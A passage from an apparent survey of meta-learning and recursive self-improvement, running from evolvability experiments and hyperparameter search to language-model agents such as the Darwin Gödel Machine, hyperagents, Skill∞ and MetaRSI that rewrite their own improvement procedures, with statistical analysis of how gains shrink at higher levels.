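A network that can change all its own weights does not need a separate parameter for each order of learning. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) showed that such a network has to reuse some of its variables. For example, a layer with N activations can have N² weights, so each activation has to contribute to changes in many weights.

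They also showed that self-reference does not let a network represent anything new. A large enough ordinary network with memory can store a self-referential network's weights there and imitate every change to them. Self-reference matters when no outside procedure trains the network, because an ordinary network's weights would then keep their initial values.

Lu and colleagues' selection method gives better versions more computing time and usually keeps many versions. It sorts recent versions into ranges by performance and runs those in the higher ranges exponentially more often. It can also run only the current best version, but if their argument is right, this would remove most of the selection for higher orders. Their experiments do not test that prediction, because both sides of the comparison with random noise used the same selection method.

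Kirsch and Schmidhuber also tested a pair of levers that swapped roles at random times. The network learned to switch levers only when its inputs included the reward, so it had acquired a way of learning as well as a fixed habit. Kirsch later acknowledged that the system settles on a fixed solution instead of improving indefinitely, which he expected given such simple tasks. The self-referential version of the number model grows exponentially partly because its fitness has no maximum.

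Ren and colleagues list several related designs, including a 2025 network that meta-learns an algorithm for continual learning. These designs make self-reference more practical, but they do not by themselves show that selection remains effective at every order.

### Selection for evolvability in living populations

Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability. It corresponds roughly to order 1, and experiments show that selection can favour it. The Scientist's *Evolvability, observed* describes four strains of *E. coli* from a long-running experiment in which two types competed. Without new mutations, the less fit type would have died out in about 350 generations. When researchers repeated the evolution for 883 generations with ten populations of each strain, the initially less fit type almost always won because it acquired more beneficial mutations.

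Population size matters here too. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (Bloom, Lu and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that evolved proteins in a larger and a smaller population under the same mutation rate and selection pressure. Proteins from the larger population tended to tolerate mutations better.

Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, explain how competition can strengthen this kind of selection. In a large population, a lineage often needs several further mutations before it can win. Modest increases in the benefits of those mutations compound, so a lineage can win despite a large immediate disadvantage. But their calculation also shows that selection for future improvement is limited, since a mutation that rules out all further improvement can still spread if its immediate benefit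 is about 40% of the lead that the fittest individuals have over the average. The number model has no such dead ends, because a high x_0 never prevents x_1 from rising.

Its effects are also purely additive, so an increase in x_1 improves fitness by the same amount per generation whether fitness is 10 or 10 million. In microbes, adaptation usually slows as fitness rises. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* found this pattern in 12 yeast populations, although their fitness kept increasing. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, found that initially fitter *E. coli* variants had more beneficial mutations available, but that each one helped less. If improvements shrink in this way, a higher order may never produce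 the accelerating growth seen in the simulations.

The model also has no fitness penalty for extra orders. Suppose carrying order 3 reduced fitness by 5. A unit value of x_3 would then be a net loss for four generations and a net gain from the fifth, when its contribution reaches 10. A lineage that died out before then would never benefit. Biological variation does carry a penalty of this kind, because most ways of producing more useful variants also produce more harmful ones. *Wanted*, on the regulation of biological noise, argues that selection increases variability only when the useful variants outweigh the harmful ones, and otherwise reduces it. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes that biologists still debate whether selection tunes mutation rates adaptively.

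Changing environments can make the benefits large enough. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) studied self-copying computer programs. The programs evolved higher mutation rates, which helped in entirely new environments. Their evolution also changed which mutations were likely to be useful, which helped when old environments returned.

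Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, built selection between lineages into a three-year experiment with bacteria. Each lineage had to mutate back and forth between two forms, one that makes cellulose and one that doesn't. If it failed to produce the required form in time, a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it. In one group of eight lineages, one stretch of DNA evolved to mutate about 10,000 times faster than before, and the failure rate per switch fell from 26% to 10%. Without replacement, all four groups in the experiment would have died out early.

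This success depended on rivals surviving long enough to be compared and on the same two challenges recurring. Barnett and colleagues then changed how often the bacteria had to switch, and the fast-mutating stretch evolved further in response. Of these biological results, this is the closest to selection at order 2, because the rate of useful mutation was itself adapting to how often the environment changed.

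## Automated machine learning and machine-discovered learning algorithms

Engineers can search for better learners directly instead of relying on evolution. Automated machine learning (AutoML) automatically searches for model designs, settings or learning algorithms. Its most common form, hyperparameter search, is at level 1 because it changes how a network trains. A program that tunes the search method is at level 2.

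### Returns to hyperparameter search

The simplest method is random search, which draws settings at random, trains a network with each, and keeps the best. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) derives how quickly random search improves. Near the best settings, the error surface is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so the excess error (the error above the best achievable) grows as the square of the distance from the optimum. Settings with excess error below e therefore lie within a distance proportional to √e. If d settings matter, the chance that a random draw lands there is proportional to e^(d/2).

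Let R be the largest excess error in the range searched. If the bowl shape holds throughout the range and there is no noise, the median excess after k trials is

R·(1 − 2^(−1/k))^(2/d),

which for large k is about R·(0.69/k)^(2/d). As a share of R, the excess that remains is as follows.

| Trials | Two settings matter | Four settings matter | Six settings matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 79% |
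| 10 | 6.7% | 26% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 8.3% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 2.6% | 8.8% |

Most of the gain comes in the early trials. Halving the remaining gap to the best achievable result takes about twice as many trials when two settings matter, four times as many with four, and eight times as many with six.

To test a version of this law that includes noise, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 networks in each of three cases: a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. The law closely matched the best 34% to 57% of the results. A random search finds a result in that range within its first few trials, so the law describes nearly all of the search.

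To measure the noise, they retrained image classifiers 128 times with the same settings. For reasonably good settings, the error rates had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, which is enough to mislead a long search. If 100 settings were equally good, the best score would still be about 0.3 points better than the average by luck, and retraining with the winning settings would not reproduce the difference.

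A search can also favour settings that happen to suit the examples used for scoring. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call the resulting loss overtuning. They reanalysed seven large collections of published searches and compared each search with its default setting or the first one it tried. In about 38.5% of the searches, the best improvement on separate test data was less than 0.001, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Of the remaining searches, about 60% showed no overtuning, but about 10% ended with settings that did worse on the test data than the starting point.

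Schneider and colleagues fitted a model to random searches of 500 trials and found that the odds of overtuning roughly double over the first 250 trials, then barely change. Ten times as much data roughly halves the odds. Repeatedly splitting the data into training and validation parts also reduces overtuning, but takes more computation. The signal at level 1 is therefore often too small or too unreliable to support a long search, especially when data are scarce and the defaults are already good.

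### How much a better tuner could add

The law for random search also gives a rough estimate of what level 2 could contribute. If four settings matter and the error varies by up to 5 percentage points across the range searched, a single random trial leaves a median excess error of 3.5 points, and 100 trials reduce it to 0.42 points. The search at level 1 therefore gains about 3.1 points.

A better tuner that needed only half as many trials as random search would leave an excess of 0.29 points after 100 trials, a further gain of 0.12 points. Even a perfect tuner that found the best settings on its first trial could gain only 0.42 points more than random search.

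The level-2 gain of 0.12 points is also no larger than the standard deviation between retrained networks in the image experiment, so it takes far more computation to detect than the larger gain at the level below. With this much noise, measuring the level-2 gain with a standard error a quarter of its size would take 32 complete searches with each tuner, or 6,400 trained networks in total.

A better tuner helps more when trials are scarce. In the same example, random search leaves an excess of 1.3 points after ten trials. This matters for large models, which take too much computation to tune by extensive search. As Lourie and colleagues describe, researchers instead look for training recipes that work across model sizes.

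### Tuning the tuner

Bayesian optimization is a common alternative to random search. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, uses the model to choose a promising setting, tries that setting and updates the model. The method has its own hyperparameters, such as the type of statistical model and the balance between trying unfamiliar settings and refining good ones.

Lindauer, Feurer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Assessing the Impact of Bayesian Optimization's Own Hyperparameters*, tuned between 15 and 24 of these hyperparameters. They used three versions of Bayesian optimization and three families of problems: mathematical test functions, settings for an older type of classifier, and settings and sizes for small neural networks. They tuned on all but one problem in a family and tested on the one left out. The tuned version did significantly better than the default in five of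 the nine combinations of version and family.

On a different family of problems, the tuned versions did worse than the default in six of the 18 combinations. The tuned settings therefore captured some general knowledge about searching, but the default was sometimes safer on unfamiliar problems. On the mathematical functions, fewer than six of the choices accounted for the improvement.

Lindauer and colleagues scored each tuner by its distance from the known optimum, which users don't know in practice. They also replaced network training with fast statistical approximations, because tuning a tuner on real training runs can easily become infeasible. Their experiments therefore show how much the tuners could be improved with better feedback than an engineer would usually have.

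A more ambitious approach is to search for the optimizer's design. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (Moosbauer, Binder and colleagues, 2021) defines a large family of methods that give many candidates a short trial and continue only with the best. It uses Bayesian optimization to choose a member of this family, then compares the chosen method with established ones on new problems.

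The chosen design was competitive on the two collections of problems it came from. On a separate architecture-search problem, it did worse than SMAC, an established form of Bayesian optimization. Across all the problems, it was significantly ahead of SMAC after using as much computation as 100 full training runs, but the two performed about equally by the end. Short trials account for much of the early lead, since an existing method that uses them was also ahead of SMAC at that point.

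Moosbauer and colleagues also found that several sophisticated components made little difference. For example, predicting a setting's score from the single most similar earlier trial worked at least as well as using more elaborate statistical models. A level-2 search can still be useful by showing engineers which parts of a design they can leave out.

These experiments don't give a ratio between the gains at levels 1 and 2 because they used different measures. Schneider and colleagues measured changes in test performance, Lindauer and colleagues used the logarithm of the distance from the optimum, and Moosbauer and colleagues scaled that distance by the results of random trials.

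### A common scale: auto-tuning

Research on auto-tuners offers a better comparison. An auto-tuner makes a program faster by adjusting settings such as how the program divides work among a processor's threads. Its search method has its own hyperparameters, which engineers rarely tune. In *Tuning the Tuner*, Willemsen, van Nieuwpoort and van Werkhoven (2025) tuned them for four programs on six graphics processors, 24 problems in total.

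Their score compares the best program found so far with the best that random search would have found in the same time, and averages this over the search. A score of 0 means no improvement over random search, and 1 means finding the best settings immediately. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven, 2025) used the same score and the same 24 problems to test search methods written by a language model. Combining the two experiments gives the following gains in score.

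| Search method | Tuned over a few values | Tuned for seven days over a wider range | Further gain from generated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.126 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.149 | 0.366 | 0.282 |
| Particle swarm | 0.473 | 1.002 | not tested |
| Dual annealing | 0.170 | not tested | not tested |

The first two columns measure improvement over an average choice from the small set of values. This is a weaker baseline than an expert's default, and for particle swarm it was very weak. Since no score can exceed 1, particle swarm's gain of 1.002 means its average choice scored below 0, which is worse than random search. It probably scored far below 0, because even the tuned genetic algorithm, one of the two best methods in the experiment, scored only about 0.39. Willemsen and colleagues report average improvements of 94.8% for the short tuning and 204.7%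 for the long one, but both figures depend heavily on this baseline.

The results for the genetic algorithm are more informative. Tuning its settings over a wider range for seven days added only 0.003 to the gain from trying a few values, which suggests that further tuning would have helped little. Replacing the tuned algorithm with a generated one then added 0.126. The search at level 2 had nearly stopped finding improvements because its options were too narrow, and it started finding them again once it could change the whole method.

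Willemsen and colleagues generated the new methods by having a language model write complete search programs. An evolutionary procedure ran each method on training problems, kept the four best and prompted the model for 12 revisions in each round. About a quarter of the generated methods failed to run properly or took too long. The two best scored about 0.52 on average, but the tuned genetic algorithm did better on one of the four programs.

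The 24 problems included the 12 used for training, and the other 12 used the same four programs on different processors. Researchers had also tuned the genetic algorithm and simulated annealing on the training problems, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair, but it gives little evidence about entirely new programs.

Willemsen and colleagues also went one level higher and compared methods for choosing the tuner's hyperparameters. On the same type of scale, the methods averaged 0.223, so they found good hyperparameters faster than random search. But this score measures a different search and doesn't convert directly into faster programs. For the genetic algorithm, finding the best hyperparameters sooner would save time but wouldn't improve the final result much.

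The computation was manageable only because Willemsen and colleagues could reuse measurements. They first recorded the speed of every allowed version of every program, which took about 962 hours. The tuner could then replay these records instead of running the programs. Testing all the hyperparameters this way took 172 hours, compared with an estimated 22,323 hours without the records. Even with the recording time included, this saved about 95% of the time. Recording every version is possible only when the search space is small enough.

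### Architecture search and random baselines

Neural architecture search automatically chooses which operations a network performs and how they connect. It became popular in the late 2010s, when researchers reported that it found better designs than those made by hand. But most of the early comparisons changed both the search method and the set of designs being searched. The winning networks came from an automatic search over a set of designs that people had defined, often from components that already worked well.

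Suppose an older hand-made network has an error rate of 4%, a random design from the new search space has 3%, and the design chosen by the search has 2.8%. Of the total improvement of 1.2 percentage points, the search space contributed 1 point and the search only 0.2, but someone who compared the chosen design only with the older network would credit the search with all 1.2 points.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, made the missing comparison by running random search in the same spaces. On an image benchmark and a text benchmark, random search that stopped poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method of the time. Random search did better still with weight sharing, in which many designs use one common set of weights instead of each being trained separately.

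They also found that none of the published methods they surveyed was exactly reproducible, because none of the released code included the random seeds. Most of the papers reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search, so a lucky result could look like a better search method.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods with the average performance of designs drawn at random from each method's own search space. Many of the methods did little or no better. Details of the training procedure affected the results more than the choice of architecture did. Designs in a popular search space scored so similarly that changing the random seed could change their ranking.

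The signal in these spaces was weak partly because experts had already removed most of the bad designs. Even a random choice did well, so the search had little left to improve. This resembles benchmark saturation, except that here the options were too similar to each other. A wider space would give the search a larger signal, but good designs would be rarer and harder to find.

Researchers now often widen the search space by having a language model write candidates as code, as in the auto-tuning experiment. People no longer have to list every option, but comparison with a simple baseline is just as necessary. A generated algorithm may be better because the search improved it, or because the language model had already learned good algorithms from its training data. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the final algorithm with the best of an equal number of independent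 attempts by the same model.

### AutoML-Zero: searching from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) removed much more of the human design by searching for complete learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate was a program with three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. An evolutionary algorithm changed the programs at random and kept those that did best on small tasks.

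In the first experiment, evolution started with empty programs and used training data labeled by neural networks with random weights. It discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. This was a level-1 search, but it had far more freedom than a search over step sizes.

The next experiment used a larger set of operations, and its tasks were to tell two types of small photograph apart. The best programs contained several techniques that researchers had already invented, including normalized gradients.

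The search could also adapt an existing algorithm. On tasks that required protection against memorising the training examples, the programs evolved an operation similar to dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. On tasks that required fast learning, they evolved a step size that decreased over time. The scores therefore contained enough information for the search to favour different learning rules for different needs.

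These results show that the feedback at level 1 can lead a search to learning algorithms without a human-designed starting point. But nearly all the programs in such a space are useless, so the search had to test huge numbers of them, which was possible because the tasks were small. Much of what evolution found was already known. Rediscovering gradient descent is good evidence that the search works, but it doesn't improve on the algorithms people already use.

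### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that automatic search can produce a better learning algorithm comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Most algorithms in this field train the agent to predict its future reward, then use that prediction to judge its actions. They often improve a prediction by comparing it with a later one, a method called temporal-difference learning.

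In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could discover alternatives to these concepts from data. The machine learned its rule entirely from toy problems, yet the rule had some success on Atari video games. It was still far from replacing the best human-designed algorithms.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used much more varied and difficult training environments. Its system has two networks, an agent and a meta-network. The agent outputs a probability for each action and several sets of numbers that serve as predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. The meta-network contains the learning rule.

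After the agent has played for a while, the meta-network receives the agent's outputs, the rewards and the points at which episodes ended. It uses these to calculate targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. The agent's weights are then updated to bring its outputs closer to the targets. Because the targets can depend on what happened later, the meta-network can learn to use later predictions to improve earlier ones, as temporal-difference learning does.

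The outer loop uses meta-gradients to adjust the meta-network so that agents earn more reward after they update. Many agents use the same rule to learn in different environments in parallel, and the outer loop combines the evidence from all of them. A change that helps in one environment but hurts in most others therefore tends not to last.

The first discovered rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. Its average score on those games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 13.86, higher than that of any existing rule. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl*, the predictions that had no assigned meaning came to identify important upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how uncertain the agent would be about its actions.

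The Atari result alone would be weak evidence that Disco57 is a better algorithm in general, because the outer loop had used the same games. Environments that the outer loop had not used are a much better test, and Disco57 also worked well in several of these, including the randomly generated games of ProcGen, the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack.

A second rule, Disco103, came from training on 103 environments: the Atari games, ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks. It performed better than Disco57 overall, mainly outside Atari. Its training included ProcGen, so only its results in environments outside the training set show transfer to unfamiliar tasks. The two runs differed in both the number and variety of their environments, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

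The search found its best rule after about 600 million steps per Atari game, which is surprisingly little experience for a search at this level. It equals three ordinary training runs of 200 million steps, so the outer loop could have tried only three candidate rules per game if it had tested each with a complete run. Meta-gradients instead provided feedback after short stretches of learning, and every agent's experience helped to improve the shared rule. Across all 57 games, the total was still about 34 billion steps.

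The result is good evidence that the training signal at level 1 can be strong enough to produce learning algorithms that outperform those people developed over decades. It also fits the calculations for hierarchical models, in which a general pattern becomes easier to learn when more separate cases provide evidence about it. Disco57 transferred better to new environments than the learned optimizer VeLO did to large networks, perhaps partly because the new environments were closer in scale to those used in training.

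But adding environments is different from adding levels. Human researchers designed the meta-network, chose its inputs and wrote the outer loop that trained it. They also kept some familiar concepts, such as predicting the reward that would follow each action. AutoML-Zero started with much less of this structure, but had to search a far larger space with less informative feedback.

It is also hard to tell how much of the success came from this particular way of meta-learning. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point to a severe lack of comparisons between approaches. Running a search by evolution or by a language model with the same environments and computation would show whether the outer loop itself matters or whether most of the gain comes from the breadth of the training. That comparison would measure the signal at level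 2, which the results for Disco57 and Disco103 do not establish.

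## Language-model agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

A language model can now write much of the outer loop as well. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding software made up of instructions, tools, memory and the code that controls each step. The harness is text, so an agent that can program can also rewrite its harness, including the instructions for rewriting it. In most such systems the model's weights stay the same, so all the improvement comes from the harness.

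### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a minimal example. Its improver program takes another program and a way to score it, then uses a language model to look for a higher-scoring version. The improver is later run on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agents that build and copy themselves, STOP's average performance rose over successive iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

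Since the scoring was the same for all the models, the difference probably lay in the changes they proposed. If one proposed change in three is an improvement, the highest of several noisy scores usually belongs to an improvement. If only one in fifty is, the highest score probably belongs to a harmful change that scored well by chance, and the damaged improver then proposes the next change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each iteration, an agent from the archive modifies its own code, the new version attempts a set of programming problems, and the system adds it to the archive with its score. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reports that 80 iterations raised the success rate from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and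 from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

*Darwin Godel Machine*, the paper that introduced the system, compares it with two simpler versions. In the first, the initial agent made all the modifications and never changed itself. The gains tapered off early, and the success rate on SWE-bench reached 39%. The fixed improver therefore accounts for 19 of the 30 points the full system gained, and improving the improver accounts for the other 11. The second version always modified the newest agent and reached only 23%, which is consistent with the advantage of maintaining competing lineages in evolving populations.

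This system uses a single score as the training signal for both the agent and the improver. Modifying an agent is a programming job, so a better programmer should also be a better improver. Using one score greatly reduces computation, because there is no need to test separately how well each agent improves others. But a single score works only when the task resembles self-modification. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry, which would not necessarily help it modify its own code.

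### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that even in programming, an agent's score does not reliably match how much its modified versions improve. They propose judging an agent by the combined scores of its descendants instead.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) draws the same distinction for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. An agent improves its skills by following a meta-skill, a set of instructions for improving skills. A skill may score well now even though its meta-skill produces weak successors. The paper hypothesizes that ignoring the quality of the successors is a primary reason systems with a fixed improver stall, and it adds a slower loop that revises the meta-skill.

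Suppose agent A solves 50% of the problems and its five modified versions average 48%, while agent B solves 45% and its five versions average 52%. Selection by current score favours A, although B appears to be the better improver. Testing the modified versions takes ten extra evaluations, and even these may be too few. If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so B's observed advantage of 4 points could easily be luck.

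The most direct way to evaluate a candidate improver is to give it its own run. *FreeEvolve* (2026) does this with agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The system starts a fresh run with a candidate set of improvement instructions, uses them to develop game-playing agents, then scores the instructions on the quality of those agents and the resources the run used. A single attempt at a game can last up to two hours. If a run tests ten agents on ten games each, judging one improver takes up to 200 hours of play, compared with 20 hours for one agent. Playing the games in parallel shortens the run but requires the same amount of computation.

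### What a hyperagent can change

A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which modifies agents. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues combined this design with the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The language model, the tasks and the scoring method stayed fixed. The main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing which agent to modify next, which favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. The system can therefore change how it looks for improvements, but not the criteria for judging them.

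The initial hyperagent was deliberately simple. Its task agent made a single call to the language model. Its meta agent was given the location of the code and of earlier results, and the number of iterations left, and could change anything. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 iterations on two tasks together: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward in the training version of the task and raise its body as high as possible in the test version. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

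| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

On the robot task, letting the improver modify itself roughly doubled the gain, from about 0.15 to about 0.31. But a Darwin Gödel Machine that a human had adapted to the new tasks did about as well, with no statistically significant difference from the hyperagents. On Polyglot, the hyperagents gained 18 percentage points and the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained 17. Self-modification therefore mainly replaced the work of designing an improver for each kind of task.

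### Measuring the improver separately

These results mix the quality of the improver with that of the agents it started from. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called imp@50. An improver generates up to 50 new task agents, starting from a given task agent and its descendants, and cannot change itself along the way. The best new agent on validation examples then takes a test, and

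imp@50 = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent.

Imp@50 is a training signal for the improver alone. Measuring it takes far more computation than scoring a task agent. Each new agent attempts ten training tasks and, if it does well enough, another 90, so one imp@50 measurement can take 5,000 attempts before validation and testing.

Zhang and colleagues measured imp@50 on a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most over it, counting gains less if they came many generations later. They then tried each combination of original and transferred parts.

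| Improver | Starting task agent | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Transferring the improver alone produced almost all of the gain. The improver had never worked on math grading, so it must have learned something general about improving agents. When Zhang and colleagues instead transferred agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, imp@50 was 0.0, because the human adaptations applied only to the earlier tasks.

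The transferred improvers had acquired better ways of using the scores they already received, but not a better evaluator. One had written code that recorded every generation's scores and compared recent averages with older ones. Another addition was a memory for diagnoses and plans. In one entry, the improver noted that the latest paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers and was only 52% accurate, down from 61% two generations earlier. It concluded that the previous change had overcorrected, and set explicit criteria for rejection.

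### How much of the gain was formatting

Some of the improvement from 0.0 to 0.630 comes from making the grader's answers readable to the scoring program. The original grader scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and the underlying language model may already have been able to grade many of the solutions.

An obstacle of this kind exaggerates differences between improvers. Suppose one improver has a 1% chance of fixing the format on each attempt, and another has a 5% chance. Over 50 attempts, the first succeeds 39% of the time and the second 92%. If a correctly formatted grader scores 0.6, the first improver's median result is 0.0 and the second's is 0.6. The second improver is better, but the measured difference would be much the same if its chance of success per attempt were 20% or 50%. If some runs got past an obstacle like this and others did not, the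 result would be a wide interval like the one in the second row of the table, from 0.0 to 0.560.

Starting from a grader that already works is more informative. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred improver ProofAutoGrader, which other researchers had designed for this benchmark. After 200 iterations, this time with self-modification, the score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while the average size of the grading errors barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. These are real improvements to a good system, but they are less than a tenth of 0.630. The comparison with ProofAutoGrader also doesn't show how much of the gain came from what the improver had learned earlier.

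Another experiment tested whether an early advantage compounds. Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents modify their improvers again and ran them on the grading task for 200 iterations. Runs that started from a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, and runs that started from the original reached 0.610. The difference was not significant, but with five runs of each, the test could reach the usual significance threshold only if the difference had the same sign in all five pairs. A modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

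The transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, but the others nearly caught up. The original improver could now improve itself, and both groups had less left to gain as they approached the level of ProofAutoGrader. An improver that was far better over 50 iterations therefore made little difference to the result after 200. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

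### Improving a skill for improving skills

Skill∞ avoids part of the formatting problem by scoring each improver on several kinds of task. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe a meta agent that follows a meta-skill to improve ordinary skills, then uses the same procedure to improve the meta-skill. They score a meta-skill m on a set of practice problems. In each problem q, the meta agent starts with a simple skill s_q and uses m to turn it into a better one, s*_q. The score for that problem is

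g(m, q) = S(s*_q) − S(s_q),

where S is the average success of a skill over repeated trials. The meta-skill's overall score is the average of g over all the problems.

Judging a meta-skill takes many trials. For example, if the meta agent tries four versions of the skill on each of five practice problems, and each version needs 30 trials, one judgment of the meta-skill takes 600 trials, compared with 30 for an ordinary skill.

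Tao and colleagues trained on practice tasks that were not saturated, because saturated tasks cannot rank improvers. For example, two meta-skills might each be tested on five problems, with 30 trials per finished skill. If the starting skills succeed 40% of the time, the better meta-skill might raise this to 80% and the worse one to 60%. The difference of 20 points is nearly four times its standard error. If the starting skills already succeed 97% of the time, the same two meta-skills might reach 100% and 99%, and the difference of 1 point is only 1.2 times its standard error.

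To reduce the effect of luck, a separate reviewer checks each proposed change without seeing the meta agent's reasoning. Agents see only a skill's name and description until they load it. If no agent ever loads a revised skill, any improvement in its score must be due to chance, so the reviewer rejects the revision. This check takes much less computation than repeating the trials until the false improvement disappears. The meta-skill includes the review instructions, so the system can revise them, but it cannot change the scoring.

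The table gives the results on 83 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark covering eight domains, all with the same language model and harness.

| Source of the skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Skill∞ with an improved meta-skill | 60.7% |
| Human experts | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system | 54.5% |

Improving the meta-skill added 4.8 percentage points on average, or about four tasks, though performance fell in some domains. Without this step, Skill∞ would have been slightly behind the human-written skills. Skill∞ kept its lead over those skills when Tao and colleagues changed the language model or the harness, so the improvement is less likely to have depended on one particular system.

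This 4.8-point gain is better evidence that the higher level is useful than the jump from 0.0 in the grading experiment, because the original meta-skill was already competitive with human experts. But the experiment compares only one starting meta-skill with one finished one, so it doesn't show whether a second cycle, starting from the finished meta-skill, would add another 4.8 points or nothing.

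### Gains from one round to the next

MetaRSI, the system with three levels of improver, provides some of the missing information about later rounds. The same language model performs every role, so no stronger model helps it. Unlike a hyperagent, MetaRSI can also retrain its model on data it has generated. The evaluator remains outside all three levels.

Tan and colleagues compared versions with and without a meta-update, which revises the improvement procedure between rounds. The gains are in percentage points.

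| | With meta-update | Without meta-update | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in round 2 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Gain in round 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Total gain | 26.2 | 20.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 |

Between rounds 2 and 5 in this table, the gain per round fell by 81% with the meta-update and by 86% without it. The meta-update's contribution fell from 2.3 points to 0.7. In relative terms its effect grew, raising the gain by about half in round 2 and doubling it in round 5, which could support an argument that the higher level becomes more valuable over time. The absolute figures matter more, however, for whether improvement can continue at full strength.

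If the gains shrank by a constant factor, each round gained about 58% as much as the previous one with the meta-update and 52% without it. At those rates, all further rounds together would add only 1.9 points with the meta-update and 0.8 without it. The meta-update slowed the decline a little and delayed the plateau from round 4 to round 5.

The doubling in round 5 is also hard to measure. On a test with 1,000 independent questions and a success rate near 70%, a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, the same size as the gain. Using the same questions before and after the round would reduce the error, but a ratio between two small gains would still be unreliable.

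Gains can fall even if the improver is not getting worse. A gain of 1.4 points removes 2% of the remaining failures when the success rate is 30%, but 9% when it is 85%. The later improver may have fewer failures left to fix, or the remaining problems may be harder. Freezing the improvers from rounds 2 and 5 and measuring imp@50 for each on the same new task, with the same starting agent, would help test this. If the later improver did better, the improvement procedure would still be getting stronger even though progress on the original task had slowed.

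Like other self-improving systems, MetaRSI depends on a reliable evaluator at the lowest level. A higher level can make better use of the available feedback, but it can't replace feedback that nobody knows how to collect. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working improvement loops in 22 fields. In 53 of them, the system could check its results with a test or answer key, a simulation, or an attempt to reproduce a known result. None of the 33 loops added in August 2026 relied on anything harder to check than a simulation. Eight fields had no loops, and models already had considerable knowledge of some fields that lacked an automatic check, such as history and economics.

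### Agents rarely change their strategy

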